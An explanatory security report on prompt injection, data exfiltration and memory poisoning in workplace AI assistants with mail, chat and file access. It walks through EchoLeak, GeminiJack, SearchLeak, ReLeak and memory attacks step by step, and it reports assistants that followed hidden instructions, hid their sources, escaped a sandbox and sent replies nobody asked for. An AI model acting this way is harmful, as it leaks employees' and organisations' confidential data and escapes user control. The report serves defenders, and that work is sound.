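# Security risks of AI assistants with persistent memory and access to workplace email, chat and files

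## What these assistants can read and what they remember

A workplace AI assistant uses a language model to answer an employee's requests and can operate other software on the employee's behalf. Most offices will encounter ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Microsoft 365 Copilot, or Slackbot, the assistant inside the chat service Slack. Early versions worked only with what the user typed or pasted in. Current ones can search the user's mailbox, chat messages and files, and they carry information from one conversation into later ones. These abilities are much of their appeal, but they also mean that an attacker who gains control of a single answer may reach everything the assistant can reach, and may leave something behind that alters answers weeks later.

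### One request, step by step

Suppose an account manager asks an assistant to summarise what a client said about a contract. The language model holds no copy of the client's emails. It works from its context, which is the text it is given when it answers. At this point the context contains the request, the vendor's standing instructions and perhaps some notes about the user from earlier conversations. It also lists tools for searching mail, searching chat and opening files. The surrounding software runs a tool when the model writes a call in a set format.

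The model requests a mail search for the client's name and the word "contract". The assistant's software passes the query to the mail service through a connector, a link that lets the assistant read from another system and sometimes write to it. The mail service checks which messages the user may see and returns the matches, and the software adds their text to the context. The model may then request a search of the team's chat or open the draft contract in the file store. Once it has enough information, it writes the summary. The assistant may also save a note to memory, for instance that the user handles this client.

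The user does not have to tell the assistant where to look. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that bases Gemini's answers on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, so users need not supply the background. According to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also use connected services automatically, even when the user has not selected the company-search feature. Slack says Slackbot has direct access to all public information in the workspace and to any private information the user can open. According to Slack's *Privacy Principles*, Slack's AI search also covers linked files in Google Drive, SharePoint, OneDrive and Box once the user has signed in to those services.

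Assistants can sometimes run without a new request from the user. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that a user sets up once and that then start whenever a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives. If a user has set up a Gmail task like this, a stranger can start the assistant by sending that user an email.

A session is one conversation or task, and it ends when the software discards its working text. Some data remains after that. For example, when Claude stores a chat, Anthropic keeps the connector results in it, so email passages that Claude fetched to answer a question can stay in the chat history afterwards.

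### Connectors, tokens and scopes

Nearly all connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one piece of software to use an account in another without sharing the password. With Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, for example, an administrator of the organisation's Microsoft directory first consents once on behalf of everyone. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the Claude account must also enable the connector. Each employee then signs in with Microsoft, which issues an access token, a digital credential that lets software use the account within stated limits. Anthropic's server exchanges this token for a second one that gives access to the Microsoft data, and neither the employee nor the Claude app ever holds the second token.

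An access token here typically expires after 60 to 90 minutes. The connector then uses a longer-lived credential, the refresh token, to get a new one without asking the user to sign in again. By default, the refresh token expires only after 90 days of inactivity, so an employee who uses the connector every week may not see a sign-in screen for a long time. This is convenient, but it also makes a stolen refresh token more useful to an attacker than a stolen access token.

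A token's scope is the set of data and actions it permits. Microsoft's Mail.Read scope lets an assistant read the user's mail, and Chat.Read lets it read the user's Teams chats. Sites.Read.All covers every SharePoint site the user can open. Anthropic's connector cannot work with access to only selected sites, because its search runs across the whole organisation. Other scopes permit changes. Mail.Send lets the assistant send email as the user, Files.ReadWrite.All lets it create, edit and delete files, and MailboxSettings.ReadWrite lets it create inbox rules, among other things.

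A scope sets the outer limit on what the assistant can do, and the vendor's own settings can narrow it further. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes between a Microsoft or Google approval, the switch that enables a given action in ChatGPT, and the setting that decides when ChatGPT asks the user first. Administrators can easily confuse these controls. Setting an app (OpenAI's term for a connector) to "always ask" changes only when ChatGPT asks before using the app's existing access and doesn't reduce that access.

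A connector usually uses the employee's own permissions. Anthropic states that if someone cannot open a file in the source system, Claude cannot reach it for them either. The exception is a custom connector that uses a shared credential, such as a service account not tied to any one person. It can reach everything the credential can, so an employee may get an answer drawn from files they could not open themselves. Central authorisation is different from a shared credential. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains that an administrator approves a connector once and chosen roles then receive it automatically. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking assistants to tools.) Employees no longer have to sign in individually, so they lose that chance to decline the connector.

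Connectors also differ in where the search happens. A live connector searches the source when the user asks a question, so the source's current permissions apply. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector works this way and does not cache file content. Other connectors copy documents in advance into an index, a searchable store on the vendor's side. An index can be faster, but it creates a second copy to protect, and permission changes in the source take effect in the index only after its next update. OpenAI offered administrator-managed copying of this sort, called "sync", but has since replaced it with live access, so older advice on securing ChatGPT's synced sources is out of date.

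### Four forms of memory

Persistent memory is information that the assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. The software stores this information as text outside the model and adds some of it to the context of later sessions, without changing the model. A remembered note therefore reaches the model in much the same way as a retrieved email.

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts. Microsoft explains that when a user tells Copilot they like bullet points, Copilot applies the preference from then on. Users don't always have to ask an assistant to remember something. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude now files what it learns under separate topics during the conversation, so that a deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next.

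An automatic summary condenses many past chats into a running description of the user. If someone spends a month asking about a hospital tender, the summary might describe them as leading it, even though they never asked the assistant to remember anything. ChatGPT's "improved memory" continually updates such a summary, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude's earlier memory system rebuilt one every 24 hours.

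Search over old conversations retrieves the original text rather than a distilled version. If a user asks what they decided about pricing in March, Claude searches the earlier chats and adds the matching passages to its context.

In the remaining form, a model works in the background, outside the conversation, and extracts facts from the material it reads. The clearest case is Copilot's "communication memory". itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, says that language models summarise emails, chats and meeting transcripts into key highlights, and warns that the summaries may sometimes be wrong. Slackbot does something similar with Slack messages, checking for new activity every week and saving what it finds as preferences or topics.

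The main security difference between these forms of memory is who wrote the text they draw on. A list of saved facts comes mostly from the user's own words. Background extraction also takes in what other people wrote, and some of that is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the organisation could have written. Connectors can bring other people's text into the other forms of memory too. ChatGPT, for example, may remember relevant information that it read through an app, unless the app or source forbids it. An outsider's email can therefore end up as a remembered "fact", and memory poisoning exploits this.

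Users can inspect some of these stores much more easily than others. Claude's topics, Copilot's saved memories and Slackbot's preferences all appear in a settings page where the user can read, correct or delete them. Search over old chats is also fairly transparent, because Claude shows the search as it happens and links to the chats it used. ChatGPT's memory is the hardest to inspect. OpenAI states that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. A user who finds nothing odd in the summary therefore has some evidence, but not proof, that the memory is clean.

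Copilot keeps its saved and inferred memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Administrators can search that folder with Microsoft's legal-discovery tools, but Microsoft keeps no audit log of memory actions, so nobody can check when a memory was added. In ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories saved from it.

In ChatGPT, memory belongs to the individual account and cannot be shared with colleagues, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Gemini's business settings deal more with stored conversations than with learned facts. Google keeps conversations in the Gemini app for 18 months by default (*Turn the Gemini App on or off*), but it keeps those in the side panel of Gmail or Docs indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit (Google, 2026).

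### What is on by default

The table gives the vendors' defaults for business plans in late 2026.

| Assistant | Access to work data | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI enables apps on Business. New Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set. Members sign in where an app requires it. | Users and workspace owners can turn it off. OpenAI gives no starting position for Business. |
| Claude (Team, Enterprise) | None until an owner enables a connector. Under Anthropic's standard set-up each person then signs in. | Anthropic leaves memory off until an owner turns it on. Search over past chats is on. |
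| Gemini in Workspace | Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. Google lets administrators turn sources off and advises against it. | Google saves conversation history. |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Part of Microsoft 365, so its mail, chats and files need no separate connector. | Microsoft has memory on. Communication memory is also on for licensed users. |
| Slackbot | All public content in the workspace, plus private content the user can open. | Slack builds memory from conversations unless the user turns this off. |

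Claude's memory is off until an organisation turns it on, but an organisation that has made no decision about memory in Copilot or Slackbot probably has it. These settings can also change without anyone in the organisation acting. In a notice updated in September 2026, Microsoft (2025) gave the middle of that month as the general release date for personalisation from chat history. Organisations that connected Claude to Microsoft 365 before it could send messages or edit files still have some of those actions blocked, but on or after 9 December 2026 Anthropic will switch the blocked actions to "needs approval" unless an administrator has already chosen a setting for them.

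Some settings do more or less than their names suggest. Turning Drive off as a source stops Gemini from searching it unprompted, but Gemini will still read a Drive file that the user names. Turning off conversation history in the Gemini app also disconnects the app from the Workspace apps, so an administrator cannot keep the connection without the history.

### Why the model can follow a stranger's instructions

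Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the assistant reads, so that it follows them as if the user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. The attacker types something that the database runs as a command. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules.

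A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the client's email and the remembered notes as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes. It therefore can't use the dependable defence against SQL injection, in which a program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately and the database never runs the text. Vendors mark where each part begins and train their models to give instructions from the vendor and the user more weight than instructions in a document. But the model has only learned to respect those marks, and no mechanism enforces them. The email also has to influence the output, or the model could not summarise it. The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether the model should follow it, because honest emails are full of instructions ("please send the signed copy by Friday") that the user may want carried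 out.

Training has made the habit much stronger. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, a programming assistant, running with an automatic check on risky actions. The result is impressive, but it reflects the models and the check together and covers programming, not office mail. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the rate could be higher because repeated tries at the same 72 scenarios are not fully independent. As of December 2026, OpenAI still tells administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk. Anyone planning a deployment should assume that a small share of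 injections will succeed.

The underlying weakness is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file. The user had no right to overwrite the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart.

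An assistant with a mail connector is a deputy of this sort. It has the employee's authority, and it reads whatever the sender of an incoming email has written. If the model acts on that text, every access check passes, because the token is valid, its scope covers the action and the employee is allowed to read the file. The vendors' assurance that an assistant sees only what its user may see is of little help here, because the attacker is using that user's rights.

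Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test that non-specialists can apply. An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel, which is any route by which data can leave. A mailbox provides the first two, because it holds confidential messages and anyone can write to it. Permission to send mail provides the third, but so can less obvious routes, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. Web search is also an outbound channel, and ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its search queries. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, but an injected instruction can delete files or plant a false memory even without an outbound channel.

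## How a hostile email or document makes the assistant leak data

To steal data through an assistant within a single session, an attacker needs four things to happen. First, the attacker's text must reach somewhere the assistant can read, such as the inbox or a shared folder. Second, an ordinary user request must lead the assistant to load that text into its context. Third, the model must follow the instructions in the text. Fourth, the data must leave through an outbound channel.

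Suppose an account manager asks the assistant to summarize a client's emails about a contract. A stranger has sent the manager an email that mentions the client and the contract, with instructions for the assistant further down. The mail search returns this email along with the genuine messages. If the model follows the instructions, it adds an image to its summary and writes the agreed price into the image's web address. When the manager's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the price, to the stranger's server. The manager sees a normal summary, perhaps with a broken image, and may never have opened the email. This is a zero-click attack, because the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant as usual.

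The attacker needs all four links of this chain, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. The choice of link matters, though, because if a vendor closes only one route for data to leave, the next attacker can reuse the other three links and look for another route.

### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia (2025) gives the full account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

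An email from any sender could deliver the instructions. Microsoft used a set of classifiers trained to catch injected instructions before they reached Copilot's model. The researchers got past the classifiers by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient and never mentioning AI. This made the email resemble ordinary office mail, so the classifiers had few signs of an attack to detect.

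Getting Copilot to retrieve the email was harder. Copilot adds only material that looks relevant to the question to its context, so an email about one subject would surface only when the user asked about that subject. Search systems often split long texts into chunks and index each chunk separately, so the researchers sent one very long email with parts on different topics. Each part was disguised as a guide to an everyday topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. In the team's tests, this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

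Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the large language model (LLM) to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. It is a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

Ravia coined a new term because "prompt injection" is so broad that it gives defenders little to look for. Programmers had the same trouble with "buffer overflows", a broad family of memory errors, until they singled out the overflows that happen on the stack and built a specific check for them. Similarly, a defence could watch for outside emails that cause the assistant to draw on internal data. But many legitimate emails do this too. A client's request for the latest invoice, for example, should lead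 the assistant to an internal file, provided the user agrees. The concept therefore describes the suspicious pattern well, but telling theft from ordinary business also requires some knowledge of what the user wanted.

Getting the data out took the most work, because Microsoft had several defences against it. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the researchers found that it detected only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting code that chat assistants use. It missed a less common form that puts the address on a separate line. A link still needs a click, so the researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically. The page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, blocked the attacker's server but allowed many Microsoft domains. A SharePoint service on one of these domains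 would fetch an outside address for the browser, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation, so the browser could make a permitted request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server would send the data out.

The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. As far as Aim knows, neither administrator settings nor user caution would have stopped the attack.

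The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context: the chat history, the files and messages it had fetched, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was less than the whole mailbox, but later attacks reached more data by making the assistant run new searches.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack of its kind on a major AI application. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison describes it as an extended variant of data theft attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Most of those earlier attacks needed the victim to click a link.

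### Why a search would pick the attacker's email

An assistant may never retrieve a hostile email, because it reads only a handful of messages for each question and a mailbox can hold tens of thousands. Many laboratory tests of prompt injection skip this problem by placing the hostile text directly in the context, or by having the user ask about the "latest email".

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval step on its own in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 standard document collections from search research, covering fields such as news, finance and science, the largest of which held millions of documents. When they added hostile text without any preparation and ran natural questions, the search never returned it, so the sceptic is right about careless attackers.

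The picture changes once the attacker prepares the text for the search. Systems that search by meaning use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software does the same to the user's question, compares the lists and returns the closest matches, five of them in these experiments. Chang and colleagues split the hostile text into two parts. The "attack fragment" *D* holds the instructions, and the "trigger fragment" *x*, placed in front of it, has the sole job of winning the comparison. For a question *q* and an embedding model *E*, the attacker wants an *x* that makes this score as high as possible:

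$$f(x) = \text{sim}\big(E(q),\ E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The double bar means the two texts are joined. The attacker cannot see inside the embedding model but can pay to use it. The method first draws a batch of random token sequences and scores each one. It keeps the best-scoring share and makes the tokens in those sequences more likely in the next batch. After enough rounds, the batches consist mostly of sequences that score well. The resulting trigger can be as short as ten tokens.

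With such a trigger, retrieval rates came close to 100% across the 11 collections and 8 embedding models, including commercial ones. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question with OpenAI's embedding models. The defences Chang and colleagues tried did not prevent retrieval, and adapted versions of the attack reliably got past them.

In an end-to-end test of the attack, a single poisoned email made a system of several cooperating agents, built on GPT-4o, send out SSH keys (credentials administrators use to log in to servers) in over 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that figure is a poor guide to how current models behave. The retrieval figures are less dated because they depend on the embedding model, not on the language model that reads the results.

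The attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask and have access to the embedding model that the target uses, and an outsider may not manage both. Ravia's team did not have access to the model, since Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so it used the long email with many topics instead. That cruder method worked, even though Chang and colleagues found that unprepared text was never retrieved. EchoLeak's email was probably retrieved because it contained plausible headings on subjects that employees ask about. An assistant that runs a keyword search, as in the account manager's case, may be even easier to attack, since the attacker only has to include the right words. Organisations therefore cannot rely on the size of a mailbox to keep an assistant from finding a hostile message.

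### The same chain in other products

GeminiJack, a vulnerability that the security company Noma disclosed in December 2025, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant platform for large organisations, and Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools. An attacker could send the malicious text in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification and then wait for any employee to search for budgets. The model answered the employee properly, but it also followed the document's instructions to search the organisation's mail, calendars and files for terms such as "confidential" or "salary", and placed the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server.

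Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker did not depend on what the user's own question had brought into the context, because the hostile document supplied the search terms. The attack could therefore expose data from every source that the organisation had connected and the employee could read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, organisations choose those sources in advance, and the system keeps access to them for all users' queries. A source connected for one team could therefore increase the amount of data leaked by an unrelated search.

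*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack of the same name that required one click on a link but did not require Copilot to retrieve a hostile email or document. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search page and carried a query in its address, which Copilot treated as instructions. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, filters that check for suspicious websites were unlikely to block it. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote the title of an email into an image address.

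The last steps of the attack used two older kinds of web flaw. To stop images in Copilot's answers from loading, Microsoft wrapped the finished text in a block that the browser displays as plain code. But Copilot shows its answer while it is still writing, so the browser loaded the image before the text was wrapped. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that looks up a picture from its web address. To look up the picture, Bing's server contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen title in the request.

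Many services put login codes in email subject lines, and an attacker who reads a code before it expires can get into an account that has nothing to do with Copilot. Varonis lists password-reset links, meeting notes and salary files among the other data an attacker could reach. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score on CVSS, the industry's standard 10-point severity scale, was 6.5, or medium. An organisation that ranks alerts by CVSS score alone would have given the flaw only medium priority.

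Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its shared document store, Confluence. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products, demonstrates an attack on Rovo in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. A user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and open it. Rovo does this without requiring the user's approval, and its tool for opening web pages has no protection against addresses that Rovo composes. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The label doesn't quite fit the demonstration, because the victim uploads the file, but PromptArmor says the source of the text makes no difference and names support tickets from outsiders as another route.

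More troubling for administrators, the attack works even when the organisation has switched off web search for Rovo, because that setting disables the search but not the tool that opens the results. An administrator who turned off web search to keep data inside the organisation would have had good reason to think it could not leave this way. Afterwards, the chat shows only the suggested ticket updates and no trace of the theft.

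Copilot's turn came again in December 2026. Cato Networks had by then acquired Aim Security, and the same research team returned to its old target. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three zero-click chains that turn an email into data theft. All of them start like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out the three exits:

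- **Images.** Copilot put confidential text in an image address, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with data. Microsoft's background processing later followed the link.
- **Code.** Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server.

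The generated-files route can leak data after the conversation ends, contrary to an assumption that runs through the earlier cases. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), Microsoft's servers passed on the data in tests between one and eight minutes after the chat had finished, whether or not the employee opened the file. Someone watching the chat window would not have seen the data leave. The code route contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which guarantees that these sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic.

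Antipov says the team found the flaws using AI agents supervised by Cato's specialists. The agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can automate the same work.

### What the fixes closed

| Attack | What the victim does | What is known of the fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft fixed it by June 2025. Ravia does not say which link changed. | Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia. |
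| GeminiJack | Runs an ordinary search | Google changed how the products work with retrieval and indexing, and separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. | The OECD's monitor found no reports of actual harm. |
| SearchLeak | Clicks one link | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Varonis does not say which of the three flaws it closed. | Varonis presents a proof of concept. |
| Rovo | Uploads a file, in the demonstration | None when PromptArmor published, more than two months after telling Atlassian on 23 May 2026. | PromptArmor presents a demonstration. |
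| ReLeak | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September 2026, the files flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. | Cato knows of no attacks or affected customers. |

Of the fixes described here, only Google's seems to do more than block the route by which data leaves. Noma's post says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content during retrieval. If so, Google worked on the step where the model starts treating retrieved text as instructions. However, in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's research lead says that Google has not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't check how well the fix works.

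Each of Microsoft's three ReLeak fixes corresponds to a route by which data could leave. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to stop any of the three attack chains, and that Cato blames Copilot's inability to tell untrusted content reliably from legitimate instructions. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the autumn patches improved Copilot's ability to do so.

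The history of Bing as an exit route supports that reading. Ravia published the list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images, and Bing was on it in 2025. In June 2026 Varonis used Bing to carry data out. That summer Cato reported a similar route through Bing that didn't require the user to click, and Microsoft closed it in November. Whatever Microsoft changed after SearchLeak, attackers could still use Bing as a relay. EchoLeak used Teams in the same way. A list of trusted domains offers little protection if a service on the list will contact any address it is given.

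No account records a real theft by any of these routes. For this reason, the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes GeminiJack as a hazard rather than an incident. Microsoft can examine its own servers' logs, so its statement on EchoLeak is more reassuring than a research company's remark that it knows of no victims. These attacks leave few traces on the customer's side, because the assistant uses the employee's valid access and its answer can look normal.

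The companies that reported these flaws all sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to dramatise their findings. That is a reason to discount their dramatic language, but not the flaws themselves. Microsoft patched what Aim, Varonis and Cato reported, and Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. Atlassian, by contrast, thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number but did not answer further messages. An organisation that uses Rovo should ask Atlassian whether it has since fixed the page-opening tool.

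Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak and between one and four months to fix the ReLeak flaws. Google took about five months to fix GeminiJack. Customers had no patch to install because the vendors run these services, and most could not have known during those months that they were exposed.

### How often models obey, and whether training can settle it

Unblocked ways to send data out would matter much less if models almost never followed a stranger's instructions. There is a serious case that training will get them there. In the Trajectory Labs test, which supports this view, no injection succeeded against programming assistants. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) also reports a success rate below 1% for a fixed set of familiar attacks on one email assistant. An attacker must also succeed at the other steps, so a leak is even less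 likely than the model following the instructions.

A low success rate per attempt can still add up over many attempts. Suppose an injection works once in a thousand tries, and an attacker emails it to 1,000 employees whose assistants each retrieve the message once. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice they would not be independent, because the same text sent to the same model tends to work on many people or on nobody. A good attacker would therefore look for wording that works before sending anything.

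Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested that kind of attacker by replacing the fixed attacks with an automated loop that kept adjusting the circumstances the email described, such as who was asking and on what authority. Against the same assistant, the attack success rate rose from under 1% to 96.7%. The first figure measures how well the assistant resists attacks written in advance, and the second measures how well it resists someone who learns from each refusal. A buyer needs to know the second, but a vendor's headline figure may give only the first. Cato's agents attacked Copilot itself in much the same way, and an attacker with a Copilot licence could practise in private.

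The paper's experiments include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Neither the paper's 96.7% figure nor the Trajectory Labs result gives the rate for a current office assistant facing a persistent attacker.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training will not close the gap, because an email can mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction. In their view, most defences wrongly assume that an injection is an instruction hidden in data, and try to keep the two apart. Their example of a misleading email is a request for a travel refund which states that the head of department has approved it. The wording is harmless, so whether the email is an attack depends on whether the approval is real.

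Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails to test whether filters could detect a false claim of authority. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two Meta filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test is hard because the email doesn't show whether the claim is true, but filters in real use face the same problem.

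They then gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim changed the reply rate by only a few percentage points. The main failure was that both models sent replies nobody had asked for, and the extra training made this more common. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. These models are older and weaker than the ones in commercial assistants, but the results show that training which stops familiar attacks can damage other behaviour that security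 depends on, such as reporting suspicious content.

The paper then argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate work. It uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these that would make the action proper if it were true. An assistant that cannot check the value must either accept such claims and let some attacks through, or reject them and refuse some honest requests. Even if it gets all five right, it must still judge whether acting serves the user, and an invented emergency can sway that judgement.

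The argument holds, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an assistant that cannot verify what it reads cannot be perfect, which is also true of human employees who receive a convincing fraudulent email. It does not establish a minimum rate at which attacks succeed. It also assumes that the assistant has no other evidence. If the refund approval is on record in a finance system that outsiders cannot write to, the assistant can look it up. Past dealings with the user also help, as the paper found that assistants with no such history were more likely to grant requests outside their remit. However, an attacker who corrupts the assistant's memory can plant false evidence there in advance.

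The impossibility also matters more for some ways for data to leave than for others. Hardly any honest task requires an assistant to write contract terms into an image's address, so a vendor can forbid that and lose almost nothing. Email replies are much harder to restrict. A supplier might ask the assistant to confirm a delivery date and, in the same message, to attach the current price list. If the user has approved only the first request, a rule that simply allows or forbids replies to suppliers cannot separate the two. In the paper's tests of messages that mixed several requests, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

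## How memory makes a compromise last

EchoLeak and its successors steal what the assistant can reach during one session. With persistent memory, an attacker can also steal facts and conversations that the user may have typed months earlier, or write to the memory to change how the assistant behaves in future sessions, which is known as memory poisoning. Stealing from memory still requires a way to send the data out, but a poisoned memory can do damage without one, for instance by steering a purchasing decision.

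### Stored memories as loot

Paul (2026) showed in *The Memory Heist* how a website could get personal facts out of Claude's memory during an ordinary chat. At the time, Claude's memory consisted of its daily summary and its search over old chats. Paul connected no mailbox or file store, but Willison (2026) points out that the assistant still met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, because the memory is private data and Claude's page-reading tool could both bring in hostile text and send requests out.

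Anthropic had anticipated and blocked the simplest form of the attack, in which Claude composes an address itself, such as one ending in the user's name. Claude's tool opened an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. Paul exploited the rule about links. The home page of the test site linked to one page for each letter of the alphabet, each of those pages linked to a further set, and so on, so Claude could spell out a word by following links. The site's server recorded every step.

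To get Claude to do this, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop's website behind a security check from Cloudflare, a company that shields many websites from automated traffic. The check asked AI assistants to identify their user before entering. According to Willison, the site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who looked up the address would not have seen it.

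Paul's server received his full name, employer and home town. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally. It blocked the attack by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

Paul's demonstration took only three short facts, all from the attacker's own account, and needed one web request per character. A page of text would need a few thousand requests, so the method suits passwords and names much better than whole conversations. The attack also required Claude to visit the site, and it did not involve work email or files.

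Blocking one way of stealing data leaves the stored material in place for the next attacker. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that filled Claude's chat box with a normal-looking prompt and invisible instructions. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed both, and the attacker could access conversation history and memory in a default session. Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw by the time Oasis Security published, but was still working on the other problems.

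Memory also makes file permissions less effective. An employee who leaves a project loses access to its folder, but the assistant may still hold notes and old chats about the project. An attacker who reads the assistant's memory gets those too.

### How a false memory gets in and comes back

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) includes an example from office work. A user gives the assistant an outside document and asks a question about it. The document also contains a rule unrelated to the question. The assistant answers correctly but also saves the rule to memory. In a later session, the user asks for a new calendar event. The assistant retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the attendees, so the invitation exposes the meeting to the attacker. The study also covers email, shared documents and forms as outbound channels.

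Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the same sequence in two equations. The first covers the session in which the assistant reads the hostile text:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

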